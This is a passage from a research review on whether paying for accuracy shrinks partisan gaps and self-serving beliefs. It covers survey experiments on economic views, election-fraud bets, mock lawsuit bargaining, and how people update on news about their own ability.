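With payment, 66% to 78% of the bias survived, so 22% to 34% disappeared. That reduction is not far from the average effect of payment in the combined studies, although Stein and colleagues present it as a failure of incentives. Their result differs more sharply from that of the "don't know" experiment. Stein and colleagues also let people skip rating statements they were unsure about without losing money, and this did not reduce the bias. Many partisans in 2012 knew they were guessing, whereas Stein and colleagues' participants seem to have been confident about claims they had no good way of judging.

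Peterson and Iyengar (2022), in *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment*, asked whether people would think more carefully about COVID-19 than about politics, as some psychologists expect when survival is at stake. In July 2020 they surveyed 1,447 Americans who identified with or leaned towards a party. Before each of five questions about the virus, participants chose one of five news sources and read a short report from it. Some participants, chosen at random, could earn 25 cents or a dollar for each correct answer.

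Among unpaid respondents, the parties' rates of correct answers differed by 29 percentage points on average for questions about the virus, compared with 32 points for topics such as immigration, climate change and unemployment. So the danger of the virus did not noticeably narrow the gap, although we can't know from this study how large the gap would have been for a harmless disease.

Payment raised the share of correct answers about COVID-19 by one percentage point at 25 cents and by three at a dollar, and only the three-point rise was statistically distinguishable from zero. Peterson and Iyengar report similar findings when they look at the partisan gap itself, which could change by more than overall accuracy does. For example, if all the improvement came from the party that was more often wrong, a three-point rise overall would mean a rise of about six points for that party.

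The researchers also tracked which sources people chose to read. Republicans were 34 percentage points more likely than Democrats to pick a right-leaning source, and payment did not substantially change people's choices. This could limit the effect of payment, because a person who trusts a misleading source may read it carefully and give the answer it supports, expecting to earn the dollar.

The study gives little reason to think that a larger payment would have helped. On the other political topics, 25 cents raised accuracy by five points and a dollar raised it by four. Bullock and colleagues also varied their payments, and the gap was 56% smaller at ten cents and 80% smaller at a dollar, but 75 cents had less effect than ten. With so few people at each level, these results don't settle whether larger payments work better. The sums were also all small, so the two experiments can't show what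 would happen if an answer were worth a hundred dollars.

### Two experiments around the 2024 election

While Joe Biden was president, Democrats viewed the economy much more favourably than Republicans did. By April 2025, after Donald Trump had won the November 2024 election, the reverse was true. The reversal was unusually large. Two teams tested how much of it would remain when people were paid for correct answers, and they reached opposite conclusions.

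In the preliminary paper *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) asked 1,000 Americans in September 2024 and 1,017 in March 2025 to forecast inflation over the coming year. About half of the second group had also taken part the first time. Everyone received two dollars immediately and a second payment a year later. The second payment was a fixed four dollars for some people, while others could receive up to ten dollars depending on how close their forecast came to the actual rate.

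Without the accuracy payment, supporters of the party out of power expected much higher inflation than supporters of the party in power. In September 2024, Republicans forecast 7.3% on average and Democrats 2.1%. By March 2025, the Democrats' average was 14.9%, while Republicans expected prices to fall by 1.6%. The accuracy payment narrowed the March gap, with averages of 6.3% for Democrats and −0.6% for Republicans. It had the strongest effect on supporters of the party out of power, who were Republicans in September and Democrats in March.

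Rholes and Wabitsch report that payment reduced the gap between the parties' forecasts by roughly 70% (75% in September and 66% in March). They measured the gap using the Wasserstein distance, which compares the parties' whole range of forecasts, not just their averages. If there are equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, the lowest Democratic forecast is paired with the lowest Republican one, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. The distance is the average difference within the pairs.

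Matthew Graham, a political scientist at Temple University, ran the other experiment. According to *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025), he recruited more than 2,800 Americans in April and May 2025. He asked them to predict economic growth, unemployment and inflation figures that the government had not yet published, so nobody could look up the answers. A randomly chosen part of the sample could earn a two-dollar bonus for the right number.

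Among people not offered the bonus, Republicans' answers were 0.44 standard deviations more positive than Democrats'. The gap was 0.38 among those offered it, which is about 14% smaller, but the difference was not statistically significant. When Graham instead sorted the answers by whether people expected things to improve, stay the same or get worse, the gap did not change.

The bonus did make people try harder. They spent longer on the questions and switched away from the survey window more often, presumably to look for information. Graham also asked them to write down their thoughts before they answered. Their reasoning was about as balanced with the bonus as without it, which suggests that the money did not encourage them to weigh both sides. He concludes that the gap was mostly genuine but acknowledges that his study can't rule out a small effect. He was not surprised by the result,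 because about 40% of published estimates in this field are null.

### Why the results might differ

Both teams found participants through Prolific, a survey recruitment website, and Graham's experiment began within weeks of Rholes and Wabitsch's second survey. Differences in the type of sample or in political conditions are therefore unlikely to explain much of the disagreement.

The choice of measure explains some of it. Rholes and Wabitsch's own results look quite different depending on how one describes the gap.

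| Distance between the parties, in points of inflation | September 2024, without and with payment | March 2025, without and with payment |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance | 8.6 and 2.2 (75% smaller) | 18.2 and 6.1 (66% smaller) |
| Difference between averages | 5.1 and 2.2 (57% smaller) | 16.5 and 6.9 (58% smaller) |
| Difference between medians | 1.0 and 0.1 (90% smaller) | 3.2 and 2.0 (38% smaller) |

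The rows for averages and medians include some extra participants, but that is unlikely to account for all of the differences. In March 2025, the median Democrat expected 5% inflation without payment, while the Democrats' average was 14.9% because a minority gave very high forecasts. Payment made such forecasts rarer, and the range of the middle half of Democrats' answers fell from 12 points to 3. This greatly reduces the Wasserstein distance but changes the medians less. Much of the 70% may therefore reflect fewer extreme answers, with a smaller change among ordinary Democrats and Republicans. Even so, 38% is well above the 14% in Graham's study.

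The results may also differ because of how the payments were structured. Rholes and Wabitsch paid more for a closer forecast, so a Democrat who was tempted to say 20% could earn more by saying 8%, even if the truth turned out to be 3%. Graham paid a bonus only for the right number, so the same change would have earned nothing. Rholes and Wabitsch also offered more money, up to ten dollars compared with Graham's two, although earlier experiments that varied the amount found no convincing effect.

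The time horizon could matter in either direction. Inflation over a whole year is harder to predict than a figure due out soon, which leaves more room for both wishful thinking and answers that people don't really mean. People can look up what professional economists expect for the year, and Democrats and Republicans who copied the same forecast would agree. But Graham's participants could have looked up the previous month's unemployment rate in much the same way, and the partisan gap among them hardly changed.

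The studies also asked different questions. Rholes and Wabitsch asked only about inflation and let people answer with any number, however extreme. Graham combined inflation with growth and unemployment. He found that growth forecasts tracked people's general opinion of the economy best, while answers about inflation were less stable. Payment might affect inflation forecasts more because people hold weaker views about inflation.

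Of these explanations, only the choice of measure can be checked with the published figures. Neither team randomly varied the time horizon, the choice of statistic or whether the payment rewarded near misses. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to ask the same people about next month's figures and next year's, and randomly assign some to be paid for close answers and others only for exactly right ones.

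## Does a smaller gap mean more honest answers or better reasoning?

Payment narrows partisan gaps by about a third on average, but the size of the reduction doesn't show whether people answered more honestly or reasoned better. For example, a Republican named Dan might take a survey in 2024, when Joe Biden, a Democrat, is president. The survey asks whether unemployment has risen or fallen since Biden took office. Dan answers that it has risen, although it has fallen.

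Dan may be misreporting. He remembers reading a few months ago that unemployment was down, but he enjoys criticising Biden and doesn't want to seem to praise him. Or he may have made a congenial inference. In that case he remembers no figure, so he works out an answer from his view that Biden is a bad president and his memory of a local factory that closed. He doesn't think of the trouble his own firm has had all year finding apprentices. He concludes that unemployment must be up, and he believes this when he gives his answer.

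A dollar could move Dan to the right answer whether he was misreporting or reasoning badly, but which one it was matters after the survey. If he was misreporting, he knows that unemployment is down and can use that knowledge when he votes or asks for a raise. Prior and colleagues had this possibility in mind when they called their results "good news for democracy". If he was reasoning badly, he doesn't have that knowledge. Nobody pays him to think harder in the voting booth, so he will probably reason there as he did in the unpaid survey.

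On either account, Dan's answer is more partisan than the information in his memory, so unpaid surveys exaggerate how far party loyalty keeps inconvenient facts from reaching people.

### Answers that nobody could believe

One way to detect misreporting is to ask a question that leaves no room for inference. On the first full day of Donald Trump's presidency in January 2017, his press secretary claimed that Trump's inauguration had drawn the largest audience ever. Photographs showed a much larger crowd at Barack Obama's inauguration in 2009. Over the following two days, Schaffner and Luks surveyed 1,388 American adults for *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration* (2017). They showed everyone a photo of each crowd and asked half of them which photo had more people in it.

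Among Trump voters, 15% chose the visibly smaller crowd, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters and 3% of people who hadn't voted. By party, about 15% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats chose it. A few people will always answer carelessly, but that can't explain why Trump voters made this mistake so much more often. Roughly one in eight of them seem to have given an answer they could see was false.

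Schaffner and Luks asked the other half of the sample which photograph came from which inauguration, and 41% of Trump voters were wrong, compared with 21% of nonvoters and 8% of Clinton voters. Some Trump voters may have misreported what they believed, but those who had never seen the photographs could also have sincerely guessed that their candidate drew the bigger crowd. PsyPost's *Expressive responding* (2024) reports that a later study replicated the main finding, with more Republicans than Democrats choosing the wrong crowd.

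Malka and Adelman (2022) report in their review, *Expressive Survey Responding*, that the gap between Trump and Clinton voters in giving the false answer was 9 percentage points among people without a college education and 25 points among people with one. To cheer for Trump in this way, a person has to recognise the photographs and know about the dispute. But the reanalysis of 44 studies found no sign that educated people are generally more prone to expressive responding, so the pattern may be specific to this question.

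Researchers can also check survey answers against official records. After Republican politicians attacked voting by mail during the 2020 campaign, researchers asked registered voters in Florida how they usually voted and compared the answers with the state's records. A sizeable share of the Republicans who usually voted by mail claimed that they usually voted in person. Some may have forgotten, but that is unlikely for people who had voted by mail in every recent election.

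These studies establish that some partisans knowingly give false answers, but not how much of the gap on unemployment or climate change comes from such answers. Few questions have an answer that everyone can see, and even with the photographs in front of them, only 15% of Trump voters chose the smaller crowd as the larger one.

### Announcing the payment late

Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood, who had worked with Prior on the first payment experiments, looked for a way to make misreporting cost people money without changing how they reached congenial conclusions. In a study published in 2018, they gave people figures on whether a policy had led to good results and asked what the figures showed. They announced the payment only after people had read the question. By then Dan should already have reached his biased conclusion, so the money should affect only whether he reports it.

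According to Malka and Adelman, payment made no difference when the figures supported what people already thought. When the figures contradicted their views, payment raised the share of correct answers in three of six comparisons and had no clear effect in the other three. The average rise was 4.6 percentage points. This is consistent with a modest amount of misreporting, but respondents could also have reconsidered their answers after hearing about the money. The method also works only for the first question in a survey, because people expect to be paid after that.

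Many people who correctly reported unwelcome figures then dismissed them as unreliable. Payment can therefore get people to read a table correctly without changing what they think of the policy.

Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar looked for changes in reasoning instead. In an experiment published in 2021, before their study of COVID-19, they asked about bitterly disputed subjects, such as whether millions of people had voted illegally in 2016. Before answering, people could choose an information source to consult. If payment makes people reason more fairly, it might lead them to choose less partisan sources. Payment reduced the partisan gap by about a third but had no detectable effect on which sources people chose.

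That result favours misreporting as the explanation, since people who consulted the same kinds of sources gave different answers when money was at stake. But the money could also lead Dan to read his usual source more carefully, or to remember his firm's trouble finding apprentices, so the result isn't decisive. The thoughts that people wrote down in Graham's 2025 experiment don't settle the question either, because the bonus there barely changed the partisan gap.

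### Betting on a stolen election

After Trump lost the 2020 election, most Republicans told pollsters they believed his claim that fraud had decided it. Some commentators suspected that many of them didn't mean it. Paying for correct answers is a poor way to test this, because a Republican who believes the claim will expect the researchers to count "no fraud" as correct, and so will expect to earn the money only by giving an answer he thinks is false.

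Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, avoided this problem by letting people bet on future events. In late November 2020, Trump and his allies were claiming that new evidence of fraud would persuade the courts to overturn the election result, and in July 2021 they were claiming that he would return to office that August. Both times, people could bet on whether Trump would be president on the predicted date. Someone who believed these claims could expect to win even if he thought the researchers were completely wrong about the election.

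Graham and Yair estimate that about 80% of the Republicans who predicted in November that Trump would overturn the result were sincere, as were over 90% of those who predicted his return in July. Other methods gave similar results. In September 2021, they asked 5,005 people whether Biden had won only because of fraud, on a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely). Republicans averaged 0.40 and Democrats 0.15. Asking people to put their feelings aside and report what they believed lowered the Republican average by 0.005, and adding a hint that researchers know about insincere answers raised it by 0.019. Neither change was distinguishable from zero.

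The bets test a prediction about Trump, which isn't quite the same as a belief in fraud. Someone could be certain fraud had occurred and still expect judges to ignore it. A Trump supporter might also hedge by betting against him, which would make the estimates too low.

A bigger limitation is that a bet shows whether someone means what he says, but not how he came to believe it. Dan could read only sources that insist the election was stolen, sincerely believe them, and lose money betting on Trump's return. Graham and Yair's results are therefore strong evidence against widespread misreporting on this subject, but compatible with any amount of motivated belief. People can also be sincere without being certain. About half of those who endorsed the fraud claim were confident in it, while the rest only thought it was probably true.

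### Other reasons for a changed answer

Payment could also narrow the partisan gap without making anyone more honest or more careful. Most obviously, it could lead people to look up the answers. Suppose payment leads an extra 10% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans to search for the unemployment rate, and that these people are otherwise typical of their parties. They now give the same answer, so the gap shrinks by 10%. An extra third of each party would have to search to produce the average reduction of a third, which seems unlikely in experiments that allowed only 20 or 60 seconds per question.

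Malka and Adelman also point out that payment didn't make answers more accurate overall in Bullock and colleagues' experiments, as it should have if many people were searching. But this finding also counts against the misreporting account, because people who know the truth and hide it should answer more accurately when paid for accuracy. If the gap narrows and accuracy stays the same, many people must have swapped a partisan wrong answer for a less partisan wrong answer, probably because they never knew the right one.

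When people have time to search, the terms of a payment can affect how much checking they do. In *Closing the Motivation Gap*, Qian, Shen and colleagues (May 2026) reported an experiment with 1,419 Americans on a mock social network. They taught most participants to trace an image's origin by right-clicking on it, then showed them four posts, two of which paired a real photograph with a misleading caption. Some participants earned a dollar for each image they checked, others a dollar for each post they judged correctly. The first group right-clicked on an average of 3.65 of the four images, and the second group on 2.66.

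A technical fault lost the click data for participants who had no incentive, so this comparison can't show how much payment increases checking. A week later, the researchers showed participants six posts without offering rewards. The group that had earned money for correct judgments right-clicked on about a third of the images, down from two thirds. The lack of payment probably explains part of the drop, but they had also already seen four of the six posts. While the money was on offer, the extra checking didn't make this group noticeably better than participants with no incentive at telling accurate posts from misleading ones.

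People may also give the answer they expect the researcher to consider correct. On some subjects, careful wording can reduce this problem. For instance, a survey can ask for the official unemployment rate and name the agency that publishes it. The problem is harder to avoid with rumours. The political scientist Adam Berinsky asked respondents to be sincere and tried other methods that didn't involve money. Malka and Adelman report that these methods did not change how many Republicans gave false answers about Obama's religion, or how many Democrats did so about the government's role in the September 11 attacks.

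The wording of a question can also widen a partisan gap. Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2023), in *A Measurement Gap*, tested this in 2017 with nine questions on subjects such as Obama's birthplace and global warming. One version imitated commercial polls by omitting a "don't know" option and mentioning that some people believed the false answer. With this version, people were 35 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the truth suited their party. Removing the remark made no clear difference. When the researchers also added a "don't know" option and told people that it was fine not to know, the gap fell to 21 points.

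The gap shrank by 40% without any payment. Much of the original gap seems to have come from people who didn't know the answer and guessed along party lines, neither lying nor expressing a firm belief.

Naming a party in the question has a similar effect. In a 2012 national survey, Shen and colleagues asked how unemployment had changed since the 2010 elections. They reminded some people that Republicans had won back Congress then and others that Democrats had kept the Senate. People were 14 points more likely to answer correctly when the reminder made the right answer favorable to their party. If a single phrase can move answers this far, people must be producing at least some of them on the spot, as inferences or expressions of loyalty.

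### Paying people to predict what their own side will like

In most of these experiments, researchers encourage accuracy and partisanship falls. One team also tried encouraging partisanship. In four experiments, they showed 16 news headlines, half of them true, to 3,364 Americans. In an earlier test, Democrats had been more inclined than Republicans to believe eight of the headlines, and Republicans had been more inclined to believe the other eight. The team measured bias as the number of headlines a person accepted that suited their own side, minus the number they accepted that suited the other side.

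In the first experiment, a bonus of up to a dollar for accuracy reduced this bias by 31%, from 1.91 headlines to 1.31. Nearly all of the change came from true headlines that suited the other side. People accepted 38% of these without the bonus and 52% with it. The bonus had no clear effect on how many false headlines they accepted, which suggests that they weren't knowingly endorsing false stories to support their party. Without the bonus, they seem to have dismissed unwelcome true stories too quickly, although some may have recognised that a story was true and refused to admit it.

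The second experiment, with 998 people, added a bonus for predicting which posts members of one's own party would like. Participants in the groups offered this bonus made that prediction for each headline before judging whether the headline was accurate. The table shows how many more true headlines than false ones each group accepted, out of a possible eight.

| What earned a bonus | True headlines accepted minus false ones |
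|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.02 |
| Judging accuracy correctly | 3.01 |
| Predicting what one's own party would like | 1.78 |
| Both | 2.42 |

The group with both bonuses did significantly worse than the group with only the accuracy bonus, and not significantly better than the group with none. Misreporting is a poor explanation, because these participants could earn the party bonus with their predictions and the accuracy bonus with their judgments, so giving a false judgment could only have lost them money. Thinking about how their party would react probably biased their view of what was true, which would be congenial inference. Having two tasks may also have distracted them. Either way, people in both groups that predicted their party's reaction became more willing to share stories that suited their side, whether true or false.

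In the fourth experiment, one group received no money but read that most people value accuracy and that sharing false stories damages a person's reputation. They also expected to see their score at the end. This group accepted 44% of the true headlines that suited the other side, compared with 35% in the control group and 49% in the group with a bonus. This makes it less likely that the bonus worked only by getting people to say what fact-checkers believe, because this group accepted more of these headlines than the control group without being paid to agree with fact-checkers.

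The researchers also report that the bonus closed about half of the accuracy gap between conservatives and liberals, but this compares conservatives who had a bonus with liberals who didn't. Without a bonus, liberals judged 10.9 of the 16 headlines correctly and conservatives 9.3. Conservatives with a bonus judged 10.1 correctly. The bonus made liberals more accurate too, so the gap closes by less when both groups are offered it.

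### Do unpaid answers predict behaviour better?

Malka and Adelman doubt that Dan's private knowledge would make much difference to his vote, even if he were misreporting. The loyalty that makes it satisfying to criticise Biden in a survey also makes it satisfying to vote against Biden's party. If Dan has to admit that unemployment has fallen, he can decide that presidents don't control it. In an experiment they describe, partisans who accepted unwelcome news about the economy changed how responsible they thought the government was for it. On this view, people mostly use facts to justify their votes, and can find another justification if they have to give one up.

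Unpaid answers could be a better guide than paid ones to what people will do. Malka and Adelman cite Bullock and colleagues' finding that answers about the economy predicted vote choice less well when people could win money for being correct. Malka and Adelman think the money suppressed the loyalty that drives both the answers and the votes.

They also rely on an experiment by Andrea Robbett and Peter Matthews, in which everyone could earn money for correct answers to political questions. Some people were paid based on their own answer alone, while others voted in groups and were paid only if a majority was right. The partisan gap was about 5 percentage points among people who answered alone and about 13 points among those who voted. Caplan's theory would predict this difference, since a single vote rarely decides the result. Malka and Adelman conclude that an ordinary survey resembles an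 election more closely than a paid survey does.

Their argument is weaker as a claim about what people believe. They cite a study from April 2020 in which accuracy payments didn't narrow the partisan gap in predictions of COVID-19 cases, and phone location data showed less social distancing in Republican-voting counties. Answers and behaviour matched in that study, but the simplest explanation is that the answers were sincere, so it isn't evidence that insincere answers predict behaviour.

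The 44-study reanalysis contains the direct reply that someone who doesn't believe a claim shouldn't count as a believer just because he acts like one. A question about which party Dan supports would probably predict his vote better than any question about unemployment, but it wouldn't show whether he had noticed that unemployment was falling. So a researcher forecasting an election may have good reason to prefer unpaid answers, but one studying what voters believe can't choose a measure by how well it predicts their votes.

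The paid answer isn't always the right measure. If Dan was misreporting, his paid answer is closer to what he believes. If he reasoned his way to the answer he preferred, his unpaid answer may be closer to the judgment he will make when he votes, and the paid one shows what he could have concluded with more thought.

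## Does paying for accuracy reduce flattering beliefs about oneself?

With political questions, payment may work partly by stopping people from cheering for their party. It can't work that way when people judge their own side of a dispute, their intelligence or their past generosity, because there is no party to cheer for. In most experiments on such beliefs, participants are paid for accuracy and still show bias. But many of these experiments paid everyone, so they don't show how large the bias would have been without payment.

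### Two sides of one lawsuit

In 1993, George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of students 27 pages of testimony from a real lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. One student in each pair played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and they had half an hour to agree on a settlement. The defendant started with ten dollars and paid the plaintiff one dollar for every $10,000 of the settlement (McAdams, 1998). If they couldn't agree, a judge's award of $30,560 would apply, but the students did not know the amount.

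Before negotiating, each student wrote down what the judge would probably award and what settlement would be fair. On average, plaintiffs predicted an award $14,527 higher than defendants did, and the settlement they considered fair was $17,709 higher. Both sides knew they had read the same testimony. The researchers had promised not to show anyone's estimates to the other side, so students had no tactical reason to exaggerate.

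In a follow-up experiment published in 1995, each student earned an extra dollar if their prediction was within $5,000 of the judge's award, according to the lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006).

The $1 bonus gave participants little reason to resist a modest bias. Suppose a plaintiff's uncertainty about the award follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $20,000. If she states her best estimate, she has about a 20% chance of earning the dollar. If she states a figure $7,000 higher, roughly half the gap between the two sides in 1993, her chance is still about 19%, so the bias costs her about a cent on average.

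The students had a better reason to be realistic once they began negotiating. Every five minutes without an agreement cost each side $5,000 in legal fees, or 50 cents of real money, and each member of a pair that never settled lost $2.50. A plaintiff who expected too much from the judge could easily lose more in fees than she could earn from the bonus. This decision stake didn't make the two sides agree about the case.

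### Reading the case before taking a side

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) also tested when the bias arises. Some students learned their roles before reading the testimony and making their predictions, while others learned them afterward, just before negotiating. Pairs settled 72% of the time when they knew their roles from the start, compared with 94% when they learned them late.

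Plaintiffs and defendants differed in their predictions only when they had learned their roles first, which was bound to happen because the other students had no roles yet when they made their predictions. The settlement rates are more informative because all the students knew their roles and had the same money at stake by the time they negotiated. If wanting to win were enough to distort someone's view of a case, students who learned their roles before predicting and those who learned them afterward should have failed to settle about equally often.

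This fits poorly with Mayraz's model, in which having a stake always biases a person's judgment. It fits better with *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997), which attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information. A student who reads the testimony as the plaintiff gives more weight to the parts that hurt the driver. A student who has already read it neutrally has an estimate in mind, and learning her role doesn't undo it.

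But the order of reading probably matters less than the 1995 figures suggest. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Knowing one's role in advance again made settlement less frequent, but the effect was much smaller, and their Bayesian analysis gave most of the credibility to a model with no effect. They still call the replication successful because the direction was the same and the extra weight students gave to arguments for their own side could fully explain the drop in settlements.

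In the original experiment, students rated the arguments after negotiating. If the replication kept that order, some ratings may reflect how the negotiation went, since a student who has just failed to reach a deal has a reason to insist that her case was strong.

### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, used the same lawsuit to look for a way to remove the bias. The participants were 49 pairs of MBA students, who could all earn money or points towards a course grade for predicting the judge's award closely. After reading the case, students in half of the pairs also read that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and then had to list some in theirs.

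| | Paid for accuracy | Paid for accuracy and listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs' predictions minus defendants' | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The students who were only paid for accuracy still disagreed by more than $20,000. Listing weaknesses removed most of that gap, even though the students did it after reading the case with their roles in mind. So they had given the unwelcome evidence too little weight, but could still find it when someone told them to look.

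A warning alone doesn't seem to be enough. In earlier work by the same researchers, telling students about the bias changed neither their predictions nor how often they settled. The students expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. Payment may have so little effect for the same reason. A bonus for accuracy rewards people for correcting their errors, but they won't look for errors in an estimate that already seems fair to them.

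It is less clear that the list made anyone more accurate. The standard errors in the paper imply that the typical difference within a pair (the root mean square, which ignores who gave the higher figure) was about $30,000 with or without the list. With the list, defendants were as likely as plaintiffs to predict the higher award, so the differences largely cancelled out in the average. Some students may have overcorrected. Others may have written what they thought the researchers wanted, a possibility that Babcock and colleagues raise. Two people who each doubt their own case can settle easily even if neither can predict the judge's decision well.

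### Believing the side one has to argue

The students in these negotiations wanted money, but people also come to favor a side when they only have to argue for it. In *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) studied 391 students at two leading American law schools. In groups of three, they held a mock Supreme Court argument about an insider trading case, with the roles of government lawyer, defense lawyer and judge assigned at random. They then predicted in an anonymous survey which side would win in the real Supreme Court.

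More than 50% of the students who had represented the government predicted that it would win, compared with less than 20% of those who had argued against it. Those who had played judges were in between. In all but one semester, the students received their roles and the case materials in class shortly before a ten-minute argument.

In two semesters, half of the students first read a reminder that they had been advocates and should now answer as neutral observers, but the reminder had no detectable effect on the bias. By contrast, when Prior and colleagues told people that accuracy mattered, partisan bias fell by as much as it did with payment. Some of those partisans probably knew they were slanting their answers and could stop when asked. But a law student who has spent half an hour building a case may sincerely believe it is the stronger one.

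Spamann doubts that motivated reasoning is the right name for this. He cites *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner 2014), in which subjects worked on a criminal case as interns for the prosecution or the defense. The bias persisted after they had given up the role and no longer had a reason to favor that side. People who search for arguments on one side remember mostly those arguments, and may then judge the case by what they remember. If so, an accuracy payment can't work by outweighing a wish to favor one side, because the subjects no longer have that wish.

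The same problem affects auditors, who may serve a client and later have to judge its accounts objectively. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* examines whether one person can do both. Its first participants came through a major accounting firm. Affiliation with one side biased people's judgments even when they had clear incentives to be objective, and their private judgments resembled their public ones.

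Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied competitive debaters, who regularly argue for positions they did not choose. At the international competitions they studied, organizers randomly assign each team to argue for or against a motion. The researchers paid debaters for accurate answers to factual questions related to the motion. Despite this experience and the payments, debaters' answers leaned towards whatever helped their side, and they were too confident in that side's position. An earlier version, *Self-Persuasion* (2019), reports that they also became more willing to donate to causes that fitted their side, which suggests that they were not merely staying in character for the survey.

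The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but neither an hour of hearing the other side's arguments nor a tenfold increase in the payment for accuracy removed them.

That last result comes from one of the more direct tests of whether money corrects this kind of belief. It agrees with Mayraz's prediction that accuracy payments have no effect. It also fits Bénabou and Tirole's account if believing her own case makes a debater more persuasive, since ten times a small payment may still be worth less to her than winning. The debaters had also chosen their arguments to support one side, so even those who tried hard to be accurate may have been relying on one-sided facts.

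### Good and bad news about ability

In a lawsuit or a debate, there is no agreed way to weigh each piece of evidence. Experiments on people's beliefs about their own intelligence can avoid this problem by giving them information whose reliability is known.

In *Managing Self-Confidence*, Möbius, Niederle, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) had people take an IQ quiz and state the probability that they had scored in the top half. Participants then received four messages saying whether they had, each with a 75% chance of being true, and stated the probability again after each one. The payments were designed to make it in participants' interest to report their beliefs honestly.

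Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining a belief with new evidence, gives how far each message should move them. A woman who starts at 50% should go up to 75% after a good message or down to 25% after a bad one. If she gets one of each, she should end up back at 50%. But suppose she gives good messages 80% of their proper weight and bad ones only 50% (measured on the log-odds scale, where equally strong messages count equally). One of each then leaves her at 58% and two of each at 66%, so she becomes more confident even though the evidence is evenly balanced.

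Möbius and colleagues found that people responded too little to news in general, and less to bad news than to good. These biases were much weaker in a control experiment in which the news wasn't about the participants.

Eil and Rao (2011) had reported something similar in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*. They ranked people in groups of ten by intelligence or physical attractiveness, and told each person whether they ranked above or below randomly chosen members. People who got good news revised their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires. People who got bad news took less account of how strong it was, and their revisions were harder to predict. When the ranks were meaningless, good and bad news had similar effects.

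Other researchers have not found the same bias. Buser, Gerhards and van der Weele (2018), in *Responsiveness to Feedback as a Personal Trait*, gave people repeated feedback on several cognitive tests. On average, people underreacted about equally to good and bad news. Coutts (2019), in *Good News and Bad News Are Still News*, found that people gave slightly more weight to bad news. The pattern was similar whether the news was about their own performance, events that affected their earnings, or events that didn't matter to them, so he warns against treating uneven updating as a sign of motivated belief.

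Coutts's comparison is important because an uneven response to news can have causes other than motivated belief. One is that people tend to state probabilities too close to 50%, as Danz and colleagues found. Suppose a woman believes she has a 70% chance of being in the top half, but always reports a number only half as far from 50% as her belief, so she says 60%. A good message raises her belief to 88% and a bad one lowers it to 44%, as Bayes' rule requires, and she reports 69% or 47%.

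A researcher who takes her first answer at face value would expect her to move from 60% to 82% after good news or to 33% after bad news. She seems to have moved 40% of the expected distance after good news and 49% after bad news. This makes her look more responsive to bad news, even though she treated both correctly. Someone who starts below 50% would look more responsive to good news. Two studies could therefore find opposite biases just because one had more confident participants.

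This doesn't explain everything, since the same illusion should appear in a neutral control if people start from similar beliefs. Drobner's work suggests that it also matters whether people expect to learn the truth. But competent studies have produced conflicting results, so the evidence doesn't support a general rule that people paid for accurate probabilities give good news about themselves more weight than bad.

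### A month later

A person may take bad news seriously when she hears it and still forget it later. Zimmermann (2020) tested this in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*. His participants took an intelligence test, were placed in groups of ten, and estimated how likely they were to be in the top half of their group. Then they learned whether they had scored higher or lower than each of three randomly chosen members. The feedback was noisy because even someone in the top half might be compared with the three best people in the group.

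Zimmermann measured some participants' beliefs immediately after feedback, and others' a month later. Those measured immediately had adjusted to both good and bad feedback. A month later, the good feedback still had its effect, but much of the effect of the bad feedback had disappeared. Participants received no new information about the test in the meantime, and a one-sided initial response can't explain the change.

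He then asked people to recall the feedback itself and paid them for correct answers. After a month, those who had received bad news remembered it less accurately than those who had received good news. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets found a similar bias among managers, who remembered their past results as better than they were.

When Zimmermann offered a much larger reward, people recalled bad feedback more accurately. They learned of the reward a month after the test, so it could not have changed how they took in the feedback. Apparently many could still retrieve the memory but did not do so without a good reason. Others may have remembered nothing and inferred that the feedback was bad because they suspected they would have remembered good feedback.

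Zimmermann's result suggests that forgotten evidence is sometimes hard to recall rather than lost. An accuracy payment can then reduce flattering beliefs even after a month, if it is large enough to be worth the effort and discomfort of remembering.

Carlson, Maréchal, Oud and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated Misremembering of Selfish Decisions*, ran five experiments in which 3,190 people divided money between themselves and strangers and later recalled how much they had given. On average, participants remembered being more generous than they were, even when they could earn money by remembering correctly.

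People remembered giving more than they had mainly when they had given less than they themselves considered fair, whether their standards were high or low. This error disappeared when they did not feel responsible for the unfair division, which shouldn't happen if they were simply forgetful. Forgetfulness could still produce some of the error, because a person who gave nothing can only err upwards, so careless answers from the least generous people would overstate what they gave.

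The payment in these experiments does not seem to have made people search for a more accurate memory, as Zimmermann's larger reward did. This may be partly because the reward was smaller and partly because the question was different. Zimmermann's participants knew that they had received a definite piece of feedback, so anyone who couldn't recall it would know they had forgotten it. Someone who gave three dollars but remembers giving four already has an answer, and she has no sign that it is wrong.

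The same distinction helps explain the lawsuit result. Listing weaknesses worked because the MBA students learned which part of the evidence they were neglecting. If they had instead been offered a payment at that point, they would have learned only that accuracy was valuable. A late payment is even less useful to someone who has never looked at the other side's evidence or retains none of it. That person would need to go back and read it, and few experiments that pay for an answer give people the time or materials to do so.

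## Does paying for accuracy reduce wishful thinking, and does paying more help?

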